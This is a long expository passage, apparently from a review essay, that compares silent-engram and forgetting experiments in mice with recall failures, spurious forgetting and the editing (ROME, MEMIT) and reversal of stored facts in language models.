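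The light experiments rule out the claim that anisomycin leaves nothing of a memory behind, but they don't show that the memory was intact and merely inaccessible. They are also compatible with Gold and King's view that an amnesic treatment weakens a memory, as long as what remains is still specific.

Roy and colleagues also made a silent engram respond to ordinary cues again. They infused anisomycin into CA1 alone and made the labelled cells there overproduce PAK1, an enzyme that promotes the growth of dendritic spines, the protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. Five days after training, the cells had as many spines as those of control mice, and the treated mice froze more than untreated amnesic mice in the shock cage but not in a neutral cage. The label still determined which cells received the enzyme, but the cage itself triggered recall. The added spines are unlikely to have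 supplied the information about which cage was dangerous.

### Strength or connections as the store

According to the dominant theory of consolidation, a memory lasts because the synapses between its cells strengthen and stay strong. The Tonegawa team's 2015 measurements don't fit this theory easily. A day after training, the labelled cells of control mice had stronger synapses and more spines than the unlabelled cells beside them. In mice given anisomycin, the labelled cells did not differ from their neighbours on either measure, but activating them with light still produced the memory.

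Anisomycin had left the pattern of connections between labelled cells intact. In slices of brain tissue, the team stimulated the fibres of labelled dentate gyrus cells and recorded from cells in CA3. Labelled CA3 cells were more likely to respond than unlabelled ones, with or without the drug. In live mice, shining light on the dentate gyrus activated labelled cells in CA3 and the amygdala more often than chance, again in both groups.

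Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa conclude that the pattern of connections stores the memory, while synaptic strength determines how easily a cue can retrieve it. They suggest that learning may activate synapses that were present but inactive. If a drug later prevents these synapses from growing stronger, they may remain as weak but working connections.

In another essay from Poo and colleagues' collection, Tobias Bonhoeffer argues that spines and synapses are the basic units of storage. Part of his evidence comes from mice that had one eye closed for a few days when they were young. Their visual cortex adapted and grew new spines. After the eye reopened, the cortex returned to normal function, but the spines stayed. When experimenters closed the eye again much later, the cortex adapted faster and grew no additional spines. Bonhoeffer takes the surviving spines to be the record of the first closure.

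These positions are more similar than they seem. A connection between two neurons consists of synapses, and a synapse with no strength doesn't connect them. Spine density is an average, so a cell could have as many spines as its neighbours but in different places. The 2015 measurements show that a memory can survive without the extra synaptic strength that consolidation normally adds, but they can't show that it would survive if that strength fell further.

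*Rehebbilitating Memory* accepts the results as evidence of a retrieval problem but disputes the cause. It argues that because another dose of the drug before the test can reverse the amnesia, animals can retrieve a memory even when the drug has prevented the usual changes in their cells. Missing spines would then not be enough to explain the failure. Settling the point would require counting spines in animals that recover this way. On either explanation, the amnesia is largely an access failure.

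### Mice with Alzheimer's mutations

Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer's*, studied mice with mutations linked to Alzheimer's disease. At seven months, before amyloid plaques appeared, the mice froze normally in the shock cage an hour after training but not a day later, which rules out a simple failure to encode the memory. When light activated the labelled cells in a different cage, the mice froze as much as healthy mice did. Repeated light sessions did not restore ordinary recall.

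The researchers restored recall with a different kind of stimulation. They labelled cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the dentate gyrus with its main input, and used rapid pulses of light to strengthen the connections between the cells that had been active during training. The dentate gyrus cells regained their spines, and the mice froze in the shock cage without any light. Killing the labelled dentate gyrus cells reduced the freezing again, so the recovery depended on them. When the researchers strengthened a much broader set of connections instead, the mice still failed the test.

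*Chemogenetic manipulation of learning‐tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits*, a 2025 study of another Alzheimer's model, reports a similar rescue. It used engineered receptors instead of light to reactivate cells in the entorhinal cortex and dentate gyrus.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to patients. On the website Alzforum, a researcher at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science objected that the mice in Roy and colleagues' study are not models of early Alzheimer's, because patients at that stage already have tau pathology and are losing neurons. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that storage may fail later in the disease, as neurons degenerate.

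### Memories from infancy

Young mice forget quickly. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (Power, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), mice given shocks at 17 days old froze in the cage a day later, but after eight days they froze no more than mice that had never had a shock.

Power and colleagues permanently labelled cells in infant mice and waited until the mice were 63 days old. Shining light on those cells then made the mice freeze. Mice that had explored the cage in infancy without a shock did not freeze in response to the light, although they had just as many labelled cells. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Guskjolen and colleagues also recovered forgotten infant memories in adult mice by stimulating the dentate gyrus.

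The paper's abstract also reports that the lost infant memories were "permanently reinstated". To produce this lasting effect, however, the researchers switched on the cells that held an infant memory of a harmless cage while giving the adult mice new shocks elsewhere. The mice later froze in the infant cage but not in another. As in the similar MIT experiment, the fear was new, so only the memory of the cage can have come from infancy.

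Infant forgetting can also be prevented. Power and colleagues activated the immune systems of pregnant mice, and the male offspring still remembered the shock cage 15 days after training. These males had more labelled cells, and those cells had more spines.

### Ordinary forgetting

In these experiments, a drug, a mutation or an immature brain caused the forgetting. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues, 2024) studied healthy adult mice that forgot over time. Mice usually spend more time exploring a new object than a familiar one. A day after encountering a pair of objects, the mice preferred a new one, but after two weeks they explored old and new equally. By then, fewer of the labelled cells became active during the test, and the labelled cells had fewer and smaller spines.

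The researchers gave eight mice three minutes of light just before the two-week test and switched it off for the test. These mice preferred the new object again, while eleven mice given no light did not show a reliable preference. The size of the effect is uncertain. The preference score runs from −1 to 1, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups was 0.002 to 0.34.

One of the paper's reviewers thought a change of context could explain the forgetting. A mouse's surroundings and internal state change over two weeks, and the light may have helped by reactivating cells that represent the original setting. The forgetting would still be an access failure in that case. Another reviewer doubted that a memory should count as forgotten if a brief reminder can bring it back. O'Leary and colleagues replied that they use "forgetting" for the loss of the learned behaviour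 when natural cues are present, whether or not the engram survives.

Light can also extend a memory that was weak from the start. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice trained only briefly on the locations of two objects normally failed the test a day later. When researchers shone light on the path from CA3 to CA1, the mice explored the moved object more than the unmoved one.

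### Recognising another mouse after a night without sleep

*Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues, 2026) comes from a laboratory in Groningen. This is useful because much of the earlier evidence came from Tonegawa's laboratory and that of Tomás Ryan, one of his former co-workers. The researchers let male mice meet a stranger alongside a familiar cagemate, then kept some of them awake for six hours. The next day, rested mice spent about equal time with both, but sleep-deprived mice still preferred the stranger, as if they had never met it.

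Shining light on the labelled dentate gyrus cells five to ten minutes before the test removed that preference. The light had no effect in mice whose cells had a fluorescent label but no channelrhodopsin, so heat or the sight of the light can't explain the change. The measure still has a weakness, because a mouse passes this test by showing no preference, and a mouse with no interest in either animal would also pass.

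A second experiment dealt with that problem. Each mouse met two strangers on different days and lost sleep after both meetings. The researchers labelled the cells from only one meeting and switched them on with light before a test with both strangers present. The mice spent more time with the stranger from the unlabelled meeting, whichever meeting that was. If the light had just made them calmer or less curious, they would have treated both strangers alike. Of all these studies, this experiment gives the clearest evidence for premise 4, that what returned was specific to the lost item.

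Sarma and colleagues also gave sleep-deprived mice roflumilast, a drug already approved for people, half an hour before the test. It restored recognition one day after the meeting and, in another group, five days after. The drug reaches the whole brain, and the experimenters don't have to choose which cells it acts on. Its effect is stronger evidence on premise 2 than the effect of light, because the drug is the same in every dose and so cannot carry information about a particular stranger.

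### The experimenter's choice of cells

In *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, Hardt and Sossin (2020) think that researchers have read too much into this work. They write that, in hindsight, it is no surprise that mice repeat a behaviour when researchers reactivate the neurons that were active when the mice first showed it. Hardt had earlier found evidence that anisomycin in the hippocampus impairs storage.

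The mice with a silenced CA1 are evidence against that explanation. They also had cells labelled during a session with shocks, but shining light on those cells did not make the mice freeze. For the light to cause freezing, something had to form in the rest of the circuit during that session.

Hardt and Sossin also point out that light fires all the labelled cells at once. When a mouse explores a cage, these cells fire in sequence, and ordinary recall reactivates a much smaller share of them. This is a good reason not to assume that light-driven recall works like normal remembering, but it doesn't explain why the same unnatural pattern produces freezing only in mice that had a shock, or recognition of one stranger and not the other. The experimenter's choice of cells does limit the conclusion, as the argument about the label showed, and activation steering in language models raises a similar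 problem.

### Freezing as a sign of memory

Hardt and Sossin say that a mouse that freezes under light may be freezing without being afraid. The Tonegawa team also tested avoidance, which requires the mouse to act. They switched the light on whenever a mouse entered one part of a box, and both the 12 control mice and the 10 amnesic mice learned to avoid that part. The light also produced as much amygdala activity in amnesic mice as in controls.

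None of this reveals what the mouse experiences, but we don't need to know that to tell storage failure from access failure. Freezing is a coarse measure because it can show that a mouse still associates something with danger, but reveals little about how much detail has survived. Object and social tests are better here because the mouse has to tell two things apart.

### Recoveries that fade

In the 2015 experiment and in the first experiment with Alzheimer's mice, the mice could no longer recall the memory the next day. Such a short recovery would be a serious defect in a treatment, but it is evidence against relearning, and even a brief recovery refutes the claim that the information was lost.

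Some recoveries last longer. The Alzheimer's mice with strengthened connections still remembered six days after training. Sarma and colleagues gave some mice light three days after they had met the stranger, and two days later the mice still recognised it without any more light. A second group remembered after six days, but that result is less convincing because those mice had met the stranger again during an earlier test and may have formed a new memory then.

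### Traces outside the labelled region

Labelling cells in the dentate gyrus doesn't show that the memory is stored there, because those cells may only trigger a trace somewhere else, much as a cue does. Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa partly accept this, since they describe an engram as a set of cells spread over several regions. The 2015 team also recovered memories by stimulating labelled cells in CA1 and the amygdala.

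If a trace anywhere in the brain allowed the freezing, the mouse as a whole still stored the information. But the trace's location matters when a researcher wants to say which cells or synapses hold the information, and when stimulation fails.

### Populations that drift

The cells involved in a memory also change over time. Hardt and Sossin cite a study of spatial memory in the hippocampus in which the populations of active cells overlapped by only about 15% over 30 days, and another in which hippocampal dendritic spines disappeared within one to two weeks. If the brain has moved a memory to other cells, the labelled cells may no longer contribute much to it.

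Yet reactivating the cells that Power and colleagues labelled in infancy still made the mice freeze 46 days later. Putting the adult mice back in the old cage did not reactivate those cells more than chance, so the natural route to them had changed or weakened, while their connections to the amygdala and other regions still worked. Drift makes negative results harder to interpret than positive ones. If shining light on cells labelled a month earlier has no effect, the memory may be gone, or it may now depend on different cells.

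### What would count as loss

In one experiment from Roy and colleagues' 2017 study, stimulation failed although the memory was there. They used tetanus toxin to block the output from labelled dentate gyrus cells to CA3. Light on the dentate gyrus then had no effect in healthy or amnesic mice (12 per group), and it no longer reactivated the labelled cells further along the path. The healthy mice still froze normally when they went back to the shock cage, probably because the entorhinal cortex also connects directly to CA3. An experimenter who used only the light test would have concluded that all these mice had lost the memory.

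The result is good evidence that light can retrieve the memory only if there is a working path onwards from the stimulated cells. Light still retrieved the memory when Roy and colleagues blocked the input to the dentate gyrus instead. The result gives little support to the idea that this particular path is the memory's only store, though their conclusion that connectivity between engram cells is the basis of retained memory could be read that way.

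None of these studies found a convincing case of storage failure. Such a case would require a mouse that had demonstrably formed the memory. The nine-month-old Alzheimer's mice don't qualify, because they failed the test even an hour after training and may never have encoded the lesson. Strong light aimed at several regions would then have to fail to restore the memory, and the labelled cells in those regions would have to be no better connected to one another than chance predicts. The experimenter would also need to recover a memory with the same equipment in a mouse whose amnesia is known to be an access failure.

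Researchers have come closest to showing storage failure by destroying cells. According to the review *Engram neurons*, killing or silencing the cells that took part in a memory disrupts that memory but leaves the animal able to learn new things. Silenced cells may work again later, unlike dead ones. But the dead cells may only have been needed to reach the memory, not to store it, as with the rats whose hippocampus de Hoz and colleagues destroyed.

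Partial loss is even harder to detect with light. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes work by Golbabaei and colleagues in which newly born neurons gradually made dentate gyrus engrams less specific, so that mice generalised their fear to other cages. Shining light on the original cells might well make such a mouse freeze, and the experimenter would record a recovered memory even if the mouse could no longer tell which cage had been dangerous. The experimenter would need a test that requires the mouse to choose, like the one with the two strangers, to detect this loss.

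## Recall failures in language models that nobody edited

A language model can store a fact but fail to produce it, even when nobody has tried to make the model forget it. Calderon and colleagues measured how often this happens in 13 OpenAI and Google models, ranging from the small Gemma3-1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro.

### The same fact in different contexts

The researchers used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed a new band, Love and Money, with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model holds this fact, they gave it the article's text up to Paterson's name and let it continue, or gave it the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. They counted the fact as encoded if the model succeeded at least once.

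To test recall, they took the article away and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two were reversed and asked for the band. A model knows a fact $f$ only if

$$\forall q \in Q_f : \; g(q) > 0.5,$$

that is, if its share of right answers is above one half on every question in the set $Q_f$. The researchers ran the recall test both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

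| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Five of the 13 models encoded more than 95% of the facts. But without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of the facts.

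Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded but four out of four to count as known. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 75% of the time. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded even on the direct questions alone.

Recall failures were more common for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked reversed questions and 83% when asked direct ones.

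Calderon and colleagues argue that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the conditions in which the model learned the fact. A rare fact appears in few contexts, so few cues lead to it. A reversed question starts from the name that came last in the text. Wording seems to matter less, since they found no reliable difference in 104 comparisons between questions that followed the article's phrasing and more conversational versions.

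Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that the options include the band's name, so a model that has stored only the link from Love and Money to Paterson can try each option and see which one leads to him. Failing the open question is still an access failure, since the fact is in the model, but the multiple-choice result doesn't show that the model has stored a link from Paterson to the band.

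In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding tests. The lower figure roughly indicates how often reasoning reaches an answer by inference or a good guess. It is an imperfect baseline, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

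### Never learned, lost or still hidden

The encoding test does not fully establish premise 4 of the recovery argument, that what returned is not just a good guess. The passage before the missing name averages 116 words, and a capable model may be able to infer the name from it. Calderon and colleagues had a language model discard names that seemed guessable, but they had no reference model that had never seen the articles. Articles written after a model's training ended could have provided a similar check. If the model completed many of those correctly, some of its "encoded" facts would be guesses, and some of its apparent recall failures would involve facts it never stored.

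The test also has no category for a fact that was encoded and then lost. When a model fails both encoding tests and cannot answer the questions, Calderon and colleagues call this an encoding failure. Training may never have stored the fact, later training may have destroyed it, or the fact may be in the weights but out of reach even from its own article. To find a lost fact, an auditor would need an earlier copy of the model that passes the test for that fact and a later copy that fails it. That would establish forgetting, but not whether the failure was one of storage or access.

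### Training a model to recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) improved recall with reinforcement learning. For each training question, a model with seven or eight billion weights gave five short answers without reasoning. A larger model judged each answer right or wrong, and training made right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23% to 37% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because these gains could have come from facts learned during training, Yang and colleagues searched for test questions that resembled a training question and removed any that asked for the same fact, which reduced the test from 3,610 questions to 3,300. They also fine-tuned the models directly on the correct answers to the training questions. Test accuracy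 was then 29%, 25% and 24% respectively, so teaching the models those facts did little to help them recall others.

Before training, the researchers had also sampled 128 answers to each test question. When a model's most likely answer was initially wrong, reinforcement learning was much more likely to correct it if the right answer had already appeared in the samples. It corrected about 52% of these questions when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were right, and 6–13% when none were. A model with no right answers in 128 samples may still have been able to give one, because a 2.3% chance of success on each attempt would produce 128 failures in a row about one time in twenty.

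With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the gap had nearly closed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mostly helped the models produce existing answers in fewer attempts and did not add new ones, but they acknowledge that their sampling measure cannot prove storage. For example, 256 attempts at naming a country would include most of the world's countries, so a right answer among them is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

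Some of the gain could also come from better guessing, which removing shared facts from the test does not prevent. Results on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions, are some evidence against this. Accuracy there stayed at about 4–5% after training on that set, and training on the other sets also helped little. We would expect this result if training improved recall but the models had little relevant knowledge to begin with. However, obscure answers are also hard to guess, so questions about invented people would be a cleaner control.

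The size of the gain is uncertain too. Human raters checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and found that the judge had wrongly rejected 11 right answers in the first group and 5 in the second. The number of right answers therefore rose by 14 according to the judge but by 8 according to the raters. The samples are too small to correct the main results, but they suggest that some of the improvement came from clearer answers.

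### Forgetting that undoes itself

Researchers use the term *spurious forgetting* when later training stops a model from recalling facts it still stores. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied it in a small model whose entire training they controlled. They trained it on biographies of 4,000 invented people until it recalled every fact. For each attribute, such as city of birth, they had randomly split the possible answers in half, giving the 2,000 people in group A answers from one half and the 2,000 in group B answers from the other.

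They then trained the model on 500 new people, all with answers from the second half. Recall of group A's facts fell to 12% within about 50 steps, while recall of group B's facts was mostly unaffected. As the model learned the new facts, recall of group A's facts partly recovered, although the training data contained nothing about those people, and then slowly declined. In a second version, built more like a standard language model, recall of group A's facts fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

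This recovery meets the premises of the recovery argument unusually well. Biographies of other invented people could not have taught the model where someone in group A was born. Even when recall was at its lowest, 12%, the model ranked the right answer above all others in the same half of the answer set for 86% of group A's facts, so any answer ranked higher came from the other half.

Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a change that all the old facts shared. A model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Let $z_a(t)$ be the scores for old fact $a$ after $t$ steps of new training. Their change is

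$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t),$$

where $c(t)$ is the average change over all group A facts about the same attribute and $v_a(t)$ is the rest. When the researchers subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared. Since $c(t)$ is identical for everyone in the group, it contains no information about where any one person was born, so subtracting it could not have supplied the answer.

A simplified network explains where the common change comes from. Each fact $i$ has a *key*, a vector that stands for the question, and a *value*, its answer. The keys partly resemble one another:

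$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where all facts share $\mu$, while $e_i$ belongs to one fact and $\alpha$ sets how much they have in common. Learning a new fact also moves the hidden state of every old fact, in proportion to the overlap between their keys, which is about $\alpha$. At first all the new facts push in the same direction, towards the second half of the answers. The old hidden states move that way together and keep their positions relative to one another.

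The recovery depends on *normalisation*, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger common shift leaves a smaller share for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned which answer belongs to which new person, the shift interferes with the new facts too, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again.

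In the small model, 84% of the shift came from weights that determine what the attention layers add to the hidden state, and only 11% came from weights that determine which earlier words the model attends to. The model still attended to the relevant words, but it added a bias towards the new answers.

The researchers then tried OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. It recalled 87% of the 422 facts they tracked at the start, and 28% after 80 steps of training on invented people. They then removed the largest component of the change that training had made to each of 112 weight matrices. Recall rose to 77%, whereas removing a random component of the same size left it at 28%.

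The evidence for premise 2 is weaker for this intervention. The researchers found the component by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, so undoing the whole change would have restored the old model. Removing a random component of the same size is a weak control because it doesn't undo any training. A better control would remove a different part of the actual change. In a separate run on real products, however, Palit and colleagues showed that the edit does more than return the model to an earlier point in training. An earlier copy that knew as many of the new facts as the edited model recalled fewer of the old ones.

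The run on products also shows that a steady decline in recall can be mistaken for permanent loss. Recall of old facts was down to 55% after 400 steps and never recovered on its own during that training, but the edit raised it to 79%, three-quarters of the way back to its starting level. Palit and colleagues think the shift persisted because a product's name hints at its manufacturer, so the shift kept helping with the new facts.

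The slower decline, which differs from fact to fact, has been described as erasure. Removing the common shift doesn't reverse it, so it is a better candidate for storage failure than the collapse. A different intervention might still recover some of those facts.

### Keys, values and a network with two tasks

Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain, too, keeps keys separate from values. They compare keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a page without containing what is on it. A cue, or query $q$, retrieves a mixture of the stored values $v_n$:

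$$\hat{v} = \sum_n \alpha_n v_n, \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_n}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}.$$

(This leaves out a scaling factor, and $\alpha_n$ is now the weight on memory $n$.) Suppose there are two memories, and the query matches their keys with strengths 4 and 1. The first value then makes up 95% of the output. If the first key changes so that its match drops to 1, while the second key's match rises to 4, the first value makes up only 5%. The first value is still stored intact, but the query now retrieves mostly the second.

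They propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores values. As evidence that forgetting is a retrieval problem, they cite an experiment by Berens and colleagues in which people learned where words appeared. Over time, people recalled fewer locations, but the ones they recalled were no less precise. Lost keys could explain this result, but so could a brain that lost whole memories at once.

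To illustrate the idea, Gershman and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, which it did with about 99% accuracy, and then to tell T-shirts from trousers. After the second task, its accuracy on the digits was about 9%. Guessing between the two digits would have scored 50%, so the network was probably giving digits the labels for clothes, much as Palit and colleagues' model chose answers from the wrong half. They then multiplied the contribution of every training step from the digit task by a number $\beta$. As they raised $\beta$ above 1, the network could classify digits again without retraining. Gershman and colleagues compare this to reactivating a silent engram with light.

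The comparison is weaker than it looks. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the total changes that the two tasks made to a layer's weights. After both tasks the weights are $W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and the intervention turns them into

$$W_0 + \beta\Delta_1 + \Delta_2.$$

So the intervention adds $(\beta - 1)\Delta_1$, which is more of what the network learned from the digits. The weights keep only the total, so the experimenters need a separate record of the first task to work out $\Delta_1$. Premise 2 fails because the intervention itself supplies the information.

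The same intervention would "recover" a memory that never existed. Adding $(\beta - 1)\Delta_1$ with $\beta = 2$ to the untrained network's weights $W_0$ gives $W_0 + \Delta_1$, the weights of the network that had just learned the digits. The simulation would therefore fail a test that the mouse experiments passed, in which light did not produce freezing in mice whose CA1 had been silenced during the shocks. The simulation does show that a network can fail a task while the changes from learning it are still part of its weights, and that making those changes larger can restore performance. This is a possible explanation for amnesia in a brain, but the simulation gives no evidence that brains work this way, and Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw speculative.

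## What an edit does to a stored fact

Model editing lets developers correct outdated answers without retraining. They usually count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer, but this doesn't show what happened to the old one. The most widely studied editing methods follow exact formulas, however, so we can work out which part of the old fact an edit destroys and which it leaves intact.

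### Rewriting the value at one key

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP turns the hidden state into a vector $k$, then multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which the key $k$ stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value $Wk$ contains facts about it, such as its location in Seattle.

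To decide where to edit, they gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 won back 8.7 points, and the MLPs in the middle layers contributed much more to this effect than attention did. ROME therefore edits the MLP matrix of one middle layer:

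$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

Here $k$ is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. The vector $v^*$ is the new value. An optimiser finds it by searching for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer without much changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". The difference $v^* - Wk$ is the correction the old value needs. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions other keys commonly use, and its inverse $C^{-1}$ keeps the change small in those directions. The denominator is a number that scales the change to the right size.

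Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k'$, the edit changes the output by

$$(v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k},$$

so its effect depends on how much the two keys overlap.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of edits that replace true statements with false ones. In 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case when the prompt kept its original wording, and in 96% of cases when it was reworded. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about the Space Needle does not change its answer when prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark, which takes a separate edit.

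### Spreading the change over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, changes a layer's matrix by

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C + K K^\top)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys of all the edited subjects and the columns of $R$ are the corrections they need. $C$ again represents the existing keys, now multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them.

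MEMIT edits several layers. It first finds a hidden state at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer, then edits the layers in order, starting with the lowest. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits six layers. The lowest supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT measures the remaining gap again after each step. Because every MLP adds its output to the hidden state, the six contributions are roughly equal and add up to roughly the whole change. After 10,000 edits made at once, GPT-J gave the new answer for 97% of the original wordings and 90% of the rewordings.

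ROME forces a layer to produce the new value exactly. MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the layer's outputs for the old keys, so part of the old value can remain even at the edited key.

### A fact in a two-by-two matrix

A very small matrix shows what happens to the old answer. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula, and let the first output coordinate be support for the old answer and the second support for the new one. Before the edit,

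$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The subject's key is $(1, 0)$, which gives the output $(3, 0)$, so the old answer wins. We want the output $(0, 2)$ instead. The correction is $(0, 2) - (3, 0) = (-3, 2)$, and ROME gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

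The edited key now gives $(0, 2)$, with no support for the old answer. But a rephrasing might produce the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose output was $(4.2, 0)$ before the edit and is now $(2.4, 1.2)$. The old answer has less support than before, but still more than the new one. In this example, the new answer has more support only for keys within about 34 degrees of the edited one, and the rephrased key is 53 degrees away.

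Most rewordings of a real question keep the key much closer to the original. A language model reads from left to right, so words after the subject's name cannot change the key at that name. This helps explain why the edited model gave the new answer to 96% of the rewordings in ROME's test. A different name for the subject, or different text before it, can move the key further.

ROME has overwritten the old value at the edited key. If the top row of $W$ had been $(7, 3)$ instead of $(3, 3)$, the same edit would have produced the same $W'$, so nobody could tell from the edited matrix whether the old output at that key was 3 or 7. The only possible remnant of the old value is a faint trace in $v^*$, which the optimiser computes using the original model.

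But the second column of $W$ is unchanged and can still produce the old answer. A real model also has many other layers, and Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. If several store the same fact, a strong enough edit to one can outweigh the rest without changing them. So the edit can cause a storage failure at one key of one matrix but only an access failure in the network as a whole.

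*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit "superficial" if the model appears to have accepted the new fact but returns to the old one when given a carefully chosen prompt. The paper attributes this partly to later attention layers, which bring information about the original answer to the position where the model makes its prediction.

### Reversing edits without the original weights

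In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo edits without using the original matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. An edit has to outweigh whatever else the matrix contributes to the answer, so they expected to find it among the largest pieces and deleted those.

They tested this on 310 ROME edits in each of four models, deleting up to 15 pieces. In the best setting for each model, the next token matched the unedited model's for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J, 80% in Llama-3-8B and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. They used the unedited model only to score the results, but without those scores an auditor would not know how many pieces to delete. In Llama-3, deleting one piece restored only 5% of the original outputs.

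Other editing methods were harder to reverse. For MEMIT, reversal restored at most 75% of outputs in Mistral-7B and 55% in Qwen2.5. AlphaEdit, which avoids changing the outputs for other keys, makes edits that stand out less. Reversing its edits required deleting 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL, which restored 81% of outputs, and 2,162 in Llama-3, which restored 64%.

These methods remove the edit more reliably than they restore the old answer. With 14 pieces deleted, GPT-J gave the edited answer in 2% of cases and the original output in 80%, so it gave neither in about 18%.

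In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse some edits while keeping others. They learned how much to shrink each entry of the vectors that make up the largest pieces, instead of deleting those pieces outright. They trained without the original weights, so they used the edited model with its largest pieces deleted as the training target. The original model again served only for scoring.

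One experiment made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them. It also tried editing those 50 facts again, using AlphaEdit and the same target. The table shows how often the next token matched the unedited model's on reworded CounterFact prompts.

| Editing method and model | Before reversal | After shrinking | After editing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 21% | 96% | 85% |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 31% | 84% | 81% |
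| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 28% | 76% | 76% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 47% | 82% | 79% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 24% | 62% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 21% | 59% | 59% |

Some outputs matched before any reversal, so the gain is smaller than the final score suggests. The last column shows that editing a fact again, which writes the old answer into the weights, scores about as well as shrinking the edit in most rows. We therefore cannot tell from the success rate alone whether a method uncovered a stored answer or wrote it in again. We also need to know where the answer came from. Here, both methods took their target from the edited model itself.

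Shrinking also worked on the exact prompts used for the edits, although Jiang and colleagues had trained it only on rewordings. It preserved many of the other 50 edits. For ROME, outputs on those facts still matched the edited model's 74% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 90% in Mistral and 84% in Llama-3.

### Reversals that use the original model

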